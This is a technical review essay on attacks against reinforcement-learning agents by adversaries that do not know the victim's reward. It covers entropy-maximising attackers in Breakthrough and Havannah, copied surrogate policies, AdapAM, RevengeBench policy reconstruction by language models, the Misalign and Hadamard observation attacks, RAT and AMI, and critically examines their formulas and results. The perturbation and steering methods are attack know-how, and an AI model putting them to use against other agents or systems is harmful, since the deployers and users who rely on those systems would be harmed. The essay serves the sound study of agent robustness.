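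Probing does reveal how harmful the victim's mistakes are relative to each other. In all three versions, playing L against B lowers the victim's payoff by 3, and playing R against A lowers it by 1. An attacker that can cause mistakes, for instance by tampering with what the victim observes, can therefore tell which mistake would do more harm without knowing what payoff the victim started with.

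## Attacking by making the victim's choices less certain

An attacker that probes its victim can learn how the victim will respond, but not which outcome is worst for the victim. Fujimoto and colleagues looked for a sign of harm that an attacker could detect from the victim's behaviour alone. Their attacker steers towards states where the victim's next action is hard to predict, reasoning that an agent that doesn't clearly prefer one action is probably doing badly. They tested this on two board games and a small navigation task. One of their attackers won nearly every game, for reasons they could not explain. Others won no more often, or only slightly more often, than an attacker trained on the result of the game.

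### Why a confident victim might be winning

In many states, only a few actions are good. A Connect-4 player who is one move from winning may have a single winning column out of seven, and a well-trained agent will pick it almost every time. Fujimoto and colleagues argue that fewer of the available moves lie on a shortest path to victory as the win gets closer. If so, the victim grows more confident as it approaches a win, and an attacker that avoids states where the victim is confident will also avoid losing. Their real-world example is a self-driving car surrounded by people, which would be dangerous if it were as likely to go as to stop.

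They present this as a rule of thumb and give rock-paper-scissors as an exception. The best strategy in that game is to choose each option with equal probability, so a perfect player is as unpredictable as possible. They also don't claim that an attacker that knows the reward would do better by targeting uncertainty instead.

### Measuring uncertainty

Victim entropy measures how evenly the victim spreads its probability over its actions in a state. If the actions have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the two versions used in the attack are the Shannon entropy and the Rényi entropy of order 0.5:

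$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad H_{0.5} = 2 \ln \sum_i \sqrt{p_i}.$$

If a victim picks one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the Shannon entropy of its choice is $0.9 \times 0.105 + 0.1 \times 2.303 = 0.33$ nats, and the Rényi entropy is $2\ln(0.949 + 0.316) = 0.47$ nats. A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural.

| Probabilities of the two actions | Shannon entropy | Rényi entropy of order 0.5 |
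|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Both measures are zero when the victim's choice is certain and reach their maximum, $\ln n$, when all $n$ actions are equally likely. The Rényi version gives more weight to rare actions. Fujimoto and colleagues used the Rényi version for the board games and the Shannon version for the navigation task.

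The attacker maximises the discounted sum of the victim's entropy over the states they pass through:

$$\max_{\pi_\alpha} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t H_\nu(s_t)\Big].$$

This formula does not include the victim's reward function. But entropy is never negative and the sum stops when the game ends, so an attacker can score well just by prolonging the game.

### Explore, record, plan

To maximise the victim's entropy, the attacker must find where that entropy is high, so it has to explore before it has a score to guide it. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) studied the general problem in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent first explores an environment without rewards. It then receives a reward function and must find a good policy from its recordings, without exploring further.

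The algorithm takes each state in turn, assigns a reward of 1 for reaching it, and learns a policy for getting there. It then follows a random mixture of these policies, estimates the transition probabilities from the recorded steps, and uses them to plan for whatever reward function it is given. It can ignore states that no policy is likely to reach, because they hardly affect the expected return.

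Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Exploration by Maximizing Rényi Entropy for Reward-Free RL Framework*, simplified the exploration by training an agent to visit all combinations of state and action as evenly as possible. They tested it in a series of connected rooms with several reward functions. With 8,000 recorded steps, the agent averaged at least 87% of the best possible return under the reward function where it did worst. An agent that tried only to visit all states evenly, regardless of action, achieved 41%.

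Fujimoto and colleagues built their attack on this framework:

1. **Explore.** The attacker plays against the victim, whose policy is fixed. At each step it earns the entropy of its own policy, so it learns to vary its actions.
2. **Record.** The attacker plays more games with the policy it has learned and saves 100,000 steps. It also counts a million of the victim's actions, separately for each state. The share of each action estimates the victim's policy in that state, which gives an estimate of the victim's entropy.
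3. **Plan.** Without playing any more games, the attacker trains a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the action-value function, on the saved steps. The reward for a state is the victim's estimated entropy, or −1 if the attacker never saw the victim act there.

Their exploration step rewards the attacker for choosing actions evenly, whereas the method of Zhang, Cai and colleagues rewards visiting states evenly. Suppose five states lie in a row, and one action moves the agent to the next state while the other sends it back to the start. An agent that chooses evenly must pick the forward action four times in a row to reach the fifth state, which happens on one attempt in 16. With 20 states, it would reach the last one on one attempt in 524,288. An agent rewarded for even visits would learn to go forward more often.

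Fujimoto and colleagues observed that games grew longer during exploration and took this as evidence that the attacker was exploring adequately. But one would also expect longer games from an attacker that receives some entropy reward at every step and none after the game ends.

### What the sample bound guarantees

For a theoretical guarantee, Fujimoto and colleagues rely on a theorem by Zhang, Cai and colleagues. It gives a number of recorded trajectories, $M$, that is enough to plan well for any reward function. With probability at least $1-p$, the resulting policy comes within $3\varepsilon$ of the best possible return if

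$$M \ge c \left(\frac{L^2 S A}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2(\beta+1)} \frac{L}{A}\, \ln\!\left(\frac{SAL}{p\,\varepsilon}\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{q}{2(1-q)}.$$

In this formula, $L$ is the number of steps in a trajectory, $S$ the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $q$ the order of the Rényi entropy and $c$ a constant. When $q$ is 0.5, $\beta$ is also 0.5 and the exponent is 3.

The number is enormous even for a tiny environment. With 10 steps, 100 states, 5 actions and $\varepsilon = 1$, the term in brackets is 50,000. Its cube is $1.25 \times 10^{14}$, and multiplying by $L/A = 2$ gives 250 trillion trajectories, before the constant and the logarithm. Even then, the guarantee would be loose. The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so the total return is at most 10, and the policy could fall 3 short of the best. The experiments used 100,000 saved steps from board games with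 far more than 100 states, so the theorem gives no reason to expect good results from them.

A lower order reduces the number of trajectories needed. As the order approaches 0, the exponent falls to 2 and the same example needs about 5 billion trajectories. This matches the leading term in the bound of Jin and colleagues, $L^5S^2A/\varepsilon^2$, although their full bound has another term that is larger at this accuracy. The Rényi bound goes to infinity as the order approaches 1, where Rényi entropy becomes Shannon entropy. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists later algorithms whose data requirements grow with $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the error would take four times as much data, compared with eight times at order 0.5.

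The attack also doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires exploration that spreads visits evenly and a planner that knows the reward function exactly. The attacker has only an estimate of the victim's entropy, and its penalty of −1 lies outside the permitted range. The attacker doesn't need a guarantee for every possible reward function either. According to Jin and colleagues, such a guarantee takes roughly $S$ times as many trajectories as learning to maximise a single reward chosen in advance.

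Even with unlimited data, the theorem would guarantee only that the attacker brings the victim's entropy close to the highest achievable level, not that high entropy harms the victim.

### Longer games as a sign of harm

In the board games, Fujimoto and colleagues measured harm partly by the number of moves, because an expert player wants to win as quickly as possible. They supported this with a theorem about a victim that plays perfectly and wins a game whose only rewards are 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

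The proof works backwards from the end. The winning state has a value of 1. One move earlier, the value is $\gamma$, because the win is one step away, and two moves earlier it is $\gamma^2$. With $n$ moves left, the victim's value is therefore $V = \gamma^n$, so

$$n = \frac{\ln V}{\ln \gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a value of 0.81 means about 21 moves remain, and a value of 0.405 means about 90 remain. An attacker that stretches the rest of the game from 21 moves to 90 halves the victim's value.

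However, the victim still wins. The loss in value comes entirely from discounting, and its size depends on the discount factor the developer chose for training. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the same two game lengths would correspond to values of 0.11 and 0.00008. An owner who cares only about winning would consider both games equally good. The theorem supports counting moves as a measure of harm, but it doesn't involve entropy, so it gives no reason to think that raising entropy will increase the number of moves.

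### Attackers with access to the victim's policy

The first experiments skipped the recording and gave the attacker direct access to the victim's policy. Fujimoto and colleagues compared four attackers, each with a different reward:

- The normal attacker learned from wins and losses.
- The value attacker received the negative of the victim's value, which they describe as a form of cheating.
- The move-maximising attacker was rewarded for the number of moves it made.
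- The entropy attacker was rewarded for the victim's entropy.

They trained ten attackers of each type for 100,000 games against the same victim.

In Breakthrough, each player tries to get a pawn across the board, and pawns can only move forwards. In Havannah, players take turns placing stones on a hexagonal board and try to complete one of several shapes. The table shows the approximate results at the end of training, and includes the spread where Fujimoto and colleagues report it.

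| Attacker | Wins in Breakthrough | Moves per game in Breakthrough | Wins in Havannah | Moves per game in Havannah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% | 21 | 40% | 70 |
| Value | 40% ± 15 | 90 ± 5 | 40% | 70 |
| Move-maximising | just under 20% ± 10 | slightly over 90 | 40% | 70 |
| Entropy | 0% | more than 21 | 50% ± 10 | 64 ± 2 |

The entropy attacker made Breakthrough games longer than the normal attacker did, but it almost never won. In Havannah it won slightly more often than the others, by a margin no larger than the spread, but its games were shorter. These two Havannah results are compatible because winning quickly also shortens games, but this makes the number of moves hard to interpret.

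The way the experiment computed entropy may explain the Breakthrough result. The victim's network rates each move, and the victim normally plays the highest-rated one. Fujimoto and colleagues converted the ratings to probabilities with the softmax function, which is the same as the maximum-entropy model with a temperature of 1. Ratings should lie roughly between −1 and 1, the rewards for losing and winning. Suppose the victim has 20 legal moves, of which one wins and 19 lose. The softmax gives the winning move a probability of only 28%, and the Rényi entropy is 2.88, close to the maximum of 3.00 for 20 equally good moves. The entropy is this high even though a victim that always plays its top-rated move would win immediately.

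The length of the game and the number of legal moves the victim has affect the attacker's total much more than whether the victim has a winning move. Each extra step adds nearly 3 to the total, and reducing the victim's legal moves from 20 to 10 would lower the maximum entropy from 3.00 to 2.30. Capturing a pawn removes some of the victim's moves, so an entropy attacker has a reason to leave the victim's pawns alone and prolong the game. That would produce long games that the attacker doesn't win, but it would not explain why the Havannah games got shorter.

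This version of the attack is also not strictly reward-free, because the victim's ratings are its estimates of future reward and the softmax probabilities reveal the differences between them.

The victims may have been weak. They had trained on 500,000 games against opponents that moved at random, and they beat such opponents 95% to 99% of the time. Fujimoto and colleagues also tried self-play, but none of the resulting agents won consistently. The researchers considered the Breakthrough victim the stronger one because the normal attackers almost never beat it, though this could equally mean that those attackers had learned little.

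The test positions may have put the attackers at a disadvantage. To vary the games, a random player made the first 5 to 10 moves before the attacker took over. If the figure of 21 moves counts both players, 10 to 20 of them had been played before the attacker began, and it may often have started from a lost position.

### Winning nearly every game from observed moves

The later experiments used the full three-phase attack, in which the attacker sees only the victim's moves. Although this attacker had less information than before, it won close to 100% of its Breakthrough games. Fujimoto and colleagues trained two other attackers on recorded data for comparison. One learned from wins and losses and won about 40% of the time, with a spread of 20 percentage points. The other received a random reward of −1, 0 or 1 in each state and won about 10%. In Havannah, all three performed about the same.

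Fujimoto and colleagues call the Breakthrough result counterintuitive and offer two tentative explanations. The attacker won fewer than 1% of the recorded games, so an attacker learning from results had little signal to learn from, while entropy provided a signal at every step. The victim's value may also have been strongly and inversely related to its entropy. But both explanations apply at least as well to the attacker with direct access to the victim's policy. That attacker had a signal at every step, without sampling error, and still won almost no games.

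The two experiments differed in more than the source of the entropy:

| | Direct access to the policy | Observed moves only |
|---|---|---|
| How the attacker got the victim's entropy | from the softmax of the victim's ratings | from counts of the victim's moves |
| How it trained | by playing 100,000 games | on 100,000 recorded steps |
| Reward where it had not seen the victim act | the true entropy | −1 |
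| Breakthrough wins, entropy attacker | about 0% | about 100% |
| Breakthrough wins, attacker trained on results | about 0% | about 40% |

The last row suggests that something besides entropy contributed. The attacker that learned from wins and losses also did far better with recorded data, and even the random reward led to more wins than the normal attacker achieved by playing.

It is also unclear what the observed entropy measured, because Fujimoto and colleagues do not report how the victim chose its moves while the attacker recorded them. There are at least three possibilities.

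If the victim always played its top-rated move, it made the same move every time a position came up, and its observed entropy was zero in every recorded state. The attacker's reward would then have been 0 in those states and −1 in all others, so it would have contained no information about the victim's uncertainty.

Their agents also use $\varepsilon$-greedy play, where they usually make their top-rated move and occasionally a random one. If the victim did this with a 10% chance of moving at random, its entropy would be 1.66 in any position with 20 legal moves and 1.23 in any with 10, so the attacker would have been maximising the number of legal moves.

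The entropy would reflect how the victim rated its moves only if the victim drew them from the softmax probabilities. The attacker would then have needed to see each position many times to estimate the entropy. A position seen once has an observed entropy of zero, and one seen twice has at most 0.69, even if the true value is 3.00. If the victim made ten moves per game, a million moves would cover 100,000 games. An attacker choosing evenly among 20 moves could play its first four in 160,000 different ways, although some of these lead to the same position. Most positions beyond the opening would therefore appear only a few times, and their entropy estimates would depend heavily on how often the attacker had seen them.

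The penalty of −1, which trains the attacker to stay in positions it has recorded, may have mattered more than the entropy. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Cheng (2023) found that training on recorded data can produce good policies even when the rewards are zero everywhere or have the wrong sign. They attribute this to algorithms that avoid anything the data doesn't cover, combined with data biased towards sensible behaviour. A similar effect could have helped the entropy attacker, but it can hardly be the full explanation, because an attacker that only behaved as it did in the recorded games would have lost more than 99% of the time.

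The entropy attacker also used a discount factor of 0.5, while the two comparison attackers used 0.9, so a reward five steps away counted for 3% of its value for the entropy attacker and 59% for the others. Learning from recorded data is often easier when the attacker doesn't look far ahead, so the lower discount factor may have favoured the entropy attacker. But it would also make it hard to learn from a result that comes only at the end of the game.

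A simple control would separate these explanations by giving the attacker a discount factor of 0.5 and a reward of 0 in every recorded state and −1 elsewhere. If that attacker also won nearly every game, the victim's entropy would have played no part in the success. No one appears to have published this test or an independent replication.

The experiment shows that an attacker can defeat a particular victim after training on a score that includes neither the victim's reward nor the game's result, but it doesn't establish that the attacker succeeded by making the victim less certain.

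### An attacker in a cooperating team

In the navigation task, three agents must each reach a landmark without colliding. Their reward falls with their distance from the landmarks and with the number of collisions. Fujimoto and colleagues let a trained team run for 500 steps and then replaced one member with an attacker. They did ten runs for each type of attacker and ten with no replacement.

With the value attacker, the team's reward dropped and then levelled off at around −14, with a spread of 5. With the entropy attacker, the reward kept falling until the end of the run and the results became more variable. This continued fall suggests that agents were moving further and further from the landmarks, since three agents can have only a limited number of collisions per step.

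The attackers trained with one team and then harmed another, which makes the attack more realistic than one designed for a single fixed opponent. But the experiment did not test a replacement that acted at random, and Peng and colleagues found that such an agent can severely damage a team. The value attacker is a partial comparison, because it also deprived the team of a useful member and did less harm. However, it may have done less harm than a random agent would have, for instance by staying near the landmarks.

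The published pseudocode also leaves some doubt about what this attacker maximised. In it, the attacker computes the victim's entropy by feeding its own observation into the victim's policy. This gives the uncertainty the victim would have if it saw what the attacker sees. An attacker could increase that by moving to an unusual place, without affecting the victim's actual choices. The value attacker's reward has the same problem. This may just be a notation mistake, but if the code worked this way, the experiment didn't test whether making the victim uncertain harms it.

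### When uncertainty is good for the victim

The attack can go wrong. Suppose an attacker can steer the game into one of two positions. In position 1, the victim has four moves, all of which win. It has no reason to prefer any of them, so it plays each 25% of the time, and its entropy is $\ln 4 = 1.39$. In position 2, the victim's only legal move loses, and its entropy is 0. An attacker that maximises entropy will choose position 1 and lose the game.

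The same problem arises with the delivery robot that chooses between two corridors. If the robot follows the maximum-entropy model with a temperature of 1 and has goal X, it takes corridor 1 on 73% of its trips, and the Shannon entropy of its choice is 0.58. Blocking corridor 1 leaves only one route and reduces the entropy to 0. Under goal Y, the robot almost always takes corridor 1, so the entropy is already close to 0, and blocking the corridor reduces it to exactly 0. An entropy attacker would therefore have no reason to block corridor 1, although this is the most harmful attack available under goal Y.

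Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, used the same quantity to train an agent to help another agent, the leader, instead of attacking it. The helper doesn't know the leader's goal. They reasoned that having more options is useful for almost any goal, so the helper should maximise the leader's choice. One of their measures of choice, and the one they used in their larger experiments, is the entropy of the leader's policy.

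They first checked whether this entropy is higher when the leader does well. In a foraging game, the leader can collect an apple only if another agent stands on a different side of it. In a game of tag, the leader has to escape pursuers.

| | Leader does badly | Leader does well |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging: entropy, as a share of the maximum | 19.1% | 55.3% |
| Foraging: normalised reward | 4.0% | 94.3% |
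| Tag: entropy, as a share of the maximum | 26.9% | 56.7% |
| Tag: reward | −7.55 | −2.11 |

In both games, entropy was more than twice as high when the leader did well. A leader surrounded by pursuers has only one way to run, and one waiting for help with an apple has nothing else worth doing. A leader free to move can choose between several escape routes or apples.

Franzmeyer and colleagues then trained helpers to maximise the entropy of the leader's choices. In the foraging game, the leader did about as well as with a helper trained on the leader's own reward. In tag, three entropy-maximising helpers protected the leader better than helpers trained on its reward. The researchers think this is because entropy gives feedback at every step, while the leader's reward changes mainly when a pursuer catches the leader. Fujimoto and colleagues had suggested the same advantage for their attacker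 in Breakthrough.

Maximising the leader's choice did not always help. In one small grid world, the leader's apple lay at the end of a narrow passage, where the leader had few options. With some settings, the helper stood in the entrance and kept the leader out. Franzmeyer and colleagues could prevent this by making the helper consider what the leader could reach over a longer period, but the attack's measure covers only the victim's next action.

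Whether raising an agent's entropy hurts it therefore depends on when it has few options. If it has few options when it is close to success, as with the apple in the passage or a winning move in Connect-4, raising its entropy keeps it away from its goal. In games like tag, the agent has few options when it is in danger, so raising its entropy protects it, and an attacker who wants to harm it should lower its entropy instead. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's objective cannot tell which case applies.

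## Copying or redirecting behaviour without knowing its purpose

An attacker that doesn't know the victim's reward, or whether uncertainty hurts the victim, can instead copy the victim's policy, scramble the information that a team of victims relies on, or choose what it wants the victim to do. Researchers have presented all three as ways to attack without knowing the reward, but some of their methods still use a reward at another stage, such as choosing which agent to attack. Most of the methods require the attacker to alter what the victims observe, which is harder to arrange than acting normally in the same environment.

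### Learning a surrogate policy

A surrogate policy is the attacker's copy of the victim's policy. The simplest way to train one is to record what the victim observed, $o_t$, and what it then did, $a^\nu_t$, and to choose the parameters $\psi$ that make the recorded actions most likely:

$$\max_\psi \sum_t \log \tilde\pi_\psi(a^\nu_t \mid o_t).$$

The formula contains no reward, so an attacker can use the copy to predict what the victim will do. As with the delivery robot, the attacker still does not know what would hurt the victim.

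Copies are more useful for tampering with observations. An attacker that can read a network's weights can calculate which small change to the input would alter the network's choice. Without the weights, it can do the calculation on a copy and apply the same change to the victim's input. This works only if the change transfers, meaning that it also alters the victim's choice.

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, copied agents trained on CartPole, a simple task in which an agent keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right. The agents had learned with three different algorithms, and each copy was trained on 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 observed steps. They then trained an attacker to decide when to make the victim take the action that the copy rated worst. In episodes of up to 500 steps, the attacker lowered the victims' scores by 478 to 491 points on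 average while interfering in only 6 to 11 steps, and the number of observed steps made little difference.

For this test, however, Behzadan and Hsu assumed that every attempt to change the victim's action succeeded. In a second test, they measured how often changes calculated on the copy altered the real agent's action. For a deep Q-network copied from 5,000 steps, this happened 175 times per episode, compared with 3.3 times for one copied from 1,000 steps. In the first test, the attacker had needed about 11 successful changes against that agent, so a real attack based on only 1,000 steps would probably have failed.

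This early attack also used the victim's reward. The attacker recorded the reward at every step to estimate the value of each action, and its training score depended on how much return the victim had lost.

### AdapAM: a reward-free copy inside a reward-based attack

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, attack a cooperative team by altering one agent's observation at a time. Their method, AdapAM, works as follows:

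1. The attacker records the observations and actions of every agent in the team.
2. It trains a copy of each agent by adversarial imitation. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the copy's actions from the real agent's, and the copy learns to fool the discriminator.
3. At each step of the attack, a selection policy picks one agent and a harmful action for it to take.
4. The attacker uses the copy to find a small change to that agent's observation that should produce the chosen action.

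In step 4, the attacker looks for an altered observation $\tilde o$ that minimises

$$\lVert o - \tilde o \rVert + \max\Big(\max_{a \neq \tilde a} Z(a \mid \tilde o) - Z(\tilde a \mid \tilde o),\ 0\Big),$$

where $\tilde a$ is the action the attacker wants and $Z$ is the score the copy gives each action before converting scores into probabilities. If the copy scores the wanted action at 4.0 and the best alternative at 5.5, the second term is 1.5. It reaches zero once the wanted action is at least level with every other. The first term keeps the change small.

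Up to this point the attacker needs no reward. Chen and colleagues describe their setting as a strict black box in which the attacker has access only to observations and actions, and they say the selection policy learns by reducing the reward of the target agent. Their algorithm shows which reward they mean. The selection policy in step 3 trains on

$$r^a_t = -R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

and $R$ is the reward function of the whole team. AdapAM is therefore a harm-seeking attack that uses the victims' true reward at every training step. Only the copies are reward-free. The selection policy also reads the full state of the environment, and Chen and colleagues allow the attacker to control the chosen agent's actions during training.

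AdapAM was tested in eight environments. The table covers the six in which a team can win or lose, four from StarCraft and two from a football simulator. In the results shown, the attacker interferes at every step. MASafe, one of the comparison methods, adds random noise to the observations of all agents at once.

| Environment | Wins without attack | Wins under AdapAM | Wins under noise | Largest change, AdapAM | Largest change, noise |
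|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s5z | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| 8m | 100% | 0% | 6% | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| bane_vs_bane | 100% | 22% | 16% | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 94% | 28% | 23% | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Football, counterattack | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Football, 3 against 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Noise did about as much damage as AdapAM and needs neither copied policies nor the team's reward. AdapAM is stealthier because its changes are less than half as large and it alters only one agent's observation at a time. None of the comparison methods combines copied policies with a way of choosing the agent and the action without a reward, so the results don't show how much of this added stealth depends on the team's reward.

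### Reconstructing a policy as a program

AdapAM learns its copies from whatever the victims happen to do. An attacker that can play against the victim could instead set up situations that reveal how the victim makes decisions. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tested how well large language models can do this. The model had to write a program that behaved like a hidden one. The hidden programs were 75 policies that other language models had written for five competitive games, including poker and BattleSnake, in which snakes compete for food on a grid.

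Each attempt had five rounds. In each round, the learner saw the target play against 20 opponents and could write up to five opponents of its own as probes. In one BattleSnake run, GPT-5 planned an opponent that always chose among safe moves in the same order, so that the target's preferences would stand out. GPT-5 concluded that the target avoided unsafe squares, headed for the nearest food and preferred vertical moves when two routes were equally short.

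Rahmani and colleagues scored each program by its action distance, which runs from 0 for identical actions to 1. The measure allows for near misses. In poker, betting 90 chips where the target would have bet 100 counts as a small error, and folding counts as a large one. The main result is the share of the initial distance that the learner removed,

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{D_{\min}}{D_0},$$

where $D_0$ is the distance of a simple starting program and $D_{\min}$ is the lowest distance the learner reached in any round. A learner that goes from 0.50 to 0.14 scores 72%. The twelve models averaged between 34% and 72%. Targets that played well were no harder to copy than weaker ones.

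Probing helped less than one might expect. Four of the models also worked from observation alone:

| Learner | Average distance with probing | Average distance without probing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.23 | 0.22 |

Only DeepSeek v4 Pro gained much from probing. GPT-5.4-mini did worse in BattleSnake with probes (0.32) than without (0.21), and Rahmani and colleagues found that it often submitted opponents that stood still. The differences are uncertain because most models had one run per target and results in three of the five games varied a lot between runs, but probing is clearly of little use to a learner that cannot design a good experiment.

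These scores probably understate what an attacker could achieve. When Rahmani and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 better software tools and more time to reason, its average distance fell from 0.15 to 0.08.

They also tested whether the copies were useful by having five models write programs to beat 20 of the targets. Each model did this with only the rules of the game, with the rules and a reconstructed copy of the target, and with the target's actual code. All five won more often with the copy than without it, and more often still with the actual code. Models that did badly without help gained the most, because stronger models found good counter-strategies by playing.

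Reconstruction needs no reward, because the learner is scored only on matching the agent's actions. The counter-strategies do need an objective, but the rules of these games define it.

The targets are probably easier to copy than many real victims, because they are fixed programs of at most a few hundred lines, whereas a trained neural network may have no short description. Rahmani and colleagues point out that a low average distance can hide large errors in rare states. Attacks tend to push victims into such states. For example, a program that matched KataGo's moves in ordinary games might not misjudge ring-shaped groups as KataGo does.

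### Disrupting a team without a copy

To copy its victims, an attacker needs to see their actions, which it may not be able to do. Andam and colleagues designed their Misalign attack for an attacker that can read and alter a cooperative team's observations but knows nothing about the team's actions or rewards. They reasoned that teammates need a consistent picture of their surroundings to coordinate well. For example, if small errors make each soldier in a squad believe that a different enemy is the weakest, the squad will spread its fire across several enemies.

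The attacker first trains a network $f_\theta$ to predict each agent's observation $o_i$ from those of its teammates, $o_{-i}$. The average prediction error over $n$ agents is

$$\mathcal{L}(o) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \lVert f_\theta(o_{-i}) - o_i \rVert^2.$$

When the observations agree, the error is low. During the attack, the attacker looks for changes $\delta$ that make it as high as possible without altering any number by more than $\epsilon$:

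$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(o + \delta).$$

Both formulas contain only observations. A recording of 5,000 steps was enough to train the network, and 1,000 often worked as well.

An attacker that cannot read the observations can use a variant called the Hadamard attack. It adds a pattern of $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ to each agent's observation, with any two agents' patterns perpendicular. For example, if two agents see only the coordinates of an object, one sees it shifted by $(\epsilon, \epsilon)$ and the other by $(\epsilon, -\epsilon)$. The attacker needs to know only how many agents there are, how many numbers each one observes and the range of those numbers.

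Andam and colleagues tested both attacks in 22 environments: ten in which agents collect food on a grid, six in which robots fetch shelves in a warehouse, and six StarCraft battles. For comparison, they trained surrogate policies on 5,000 steps and used them to make each agent's best action less likely. In six of the ten food tasks, at least one of the new attacks did at least as much damage as the surrogate attack. In five of the six StarCraft battles, Misalign did more damage than the surrogate attack at many sizes of error.

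These results show that an attacker can do serious damage without a copy, but copies may still be useful. The surrogate attack only discouraged each agent's preferred action and did not plan which mistakes would hurt the team most. AdapAM does plan this, but it needs the team's reward to do so.

The food tasks give some evidence that disagreement causes the damage. Four of them come in two versions, and in the stricter one the agents can collect food only if they all act on it together. The table shows how much longer the Misalign attack made the episodes when $\epsilon$ was 0.2.

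| Grid and range of view | Ordinary version | All agents must act together |
|---|---|---|
| 8×8, full view | 52% | 104% |
| 10×10, full view | 12% | 23% |
| 8×8, limited view | 32% | 139% |
| 10×10, limited view | 14% | 66% |

The delay was larger in the stricter version every time, but this is not conclusive because a task that needs every agent may be more sensitive to any kind of error.

The case for perpendicular patterns is weaker. The Hadamard attack did more damage than random noise in the food and warehouse tasks, but it struggled to do so in at least three of the StarCraft battles. This may be because StarCraft agents observe around 100 to 300 numbers, and two random patterns of that length are already nearly perpendicular. But the warehouse robots observe up to 351 numbers, and the attack still did more damage than random noise there, so something else must contribute. Perhaps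 a constant error is harder for agents to average out than noise that changes at every step.

Both attacks are trained and used without rewards. However, Andam and colleagues measured success by the team's return, so an attacker who could not see rewards would not know how well the attacks were working. The researchers also used returns to compare network designs and to pick the most damaging type of random noise for each test. Such an attacker could reuse their settings but could not repeat these comparisons on a new team.

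### Choosing the behaviour: RAT

Misalign can disrupt a team but cannot control what the team does instead. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RAT*, start from the behaviour the attacker wants. Earlier attacks of this kind needed a target state or a complete target policy, and a complete policy is hard to write down by hand. RAT instead learns the target from comparisons. A person watches two short clips of behaviour and says which is closer to what they want, and the attacker fits a reward function $\hat r$ under which the probability of preferring clip 1 is

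$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)\big)}{\exp\big(\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)\big) + \exp\big(\sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)\big)}.$$

If the clips have total estimated rewards of 2 and 1, the model predicts that the person will choose the first clip 73% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning on $\hat r$ then produces an intention policy $\pi_\theta$, which shows the wanted behaviour in every state.

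A second network, the adversary, alters the victim's observations so that the victim behaves like the intention policy. If $\tilde s_\alpha$ is the altered version of state $s$, the adversary minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[h(s)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\nu(\cdot \mid \tilde s_\alpha)\,\big\Vert\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big].$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero only if they are equal. The attacker also learns the weight $h(s)$, which emphasises states that matter for the attack.

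The victim's reward $R_\nu$ is missing from this formula because the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$ is fixed. Training on $R_\nu$ shaped the policy, but the reward has no effect on the victim's behaviour after training. The attacker therefore faces the same problem against any two victims with the same policy, even if their rewards differ.

Bai and colleagues tested RAT on simulated robot arms. In eight tasks, the attacker tried to make the arm move an object to the wrong place and succeeded in 72.5% to 97.5% of attempts. In another eight, the attacker tried to make the arm do the opposite of what it had learned, such as closing a window instead of opening it, and succeeded in 77.5% to 99% of attempts. Random changes to the observations succeeded at most 5.5% of the time.

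RAT was also compared with a version of the older attack SA-RL that replaced the negated victim reward with a reward for the target behaviour. Even when this reward was perfectly accurate, SA-RL beat RAT in only two of the first eight tasks. This is probably because the reward measures only how good an outcome was, while RAT's intention policy provides the adversary with an action to aim for at each moment. Without the intention policy, RAT's success rate in one drawer-opening task fell from 99% to 22%.

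In these tests, a program compared the clips using the true reward for the target behaviour, and it never made a mistake. That reward describes the attacker's goal, so RAT still doesn't need the victim's reward. But the tests show little about how well the attack would work if people compared the clips. The first eight tasks used 9,000 comparisons each, which would take a person about 12 hours per task at five seconds per comparison.

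RAT also needs a lot of other access to the victim. Bai and colleagues minimise the KL divergence by gradient descent, which requires the victim's weights or a good surrogate to calculate how each change to the observation affects the victim's action probabilities. During training, the intention policy also directly controls the arm for the last part of each episode. Without this control, success fell from 99% to 68% in one drawer task and from 81% to 26% in another.

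### Steering a team through ordinary actions

An attacker that can only act in the shared environment has to influence its victims through behaviour they can observe. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) studied an attacker that controls one member of a cooperative team. The attacker uses a method called AMI to try to steer the other members towards actions that make the whole team fail.

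The attacker trains a network to predict each teammate's next action from the current state and everyone's current actions. This is a kind of surrogate, but it models how the victims react to the attacker. A common measure of influence is the mutual information between the attacker's action and a victim's next action:

$$I = H(\text{victim's next action}) - H(\text{victim's next action} \mid \text{attacker's action}).$$

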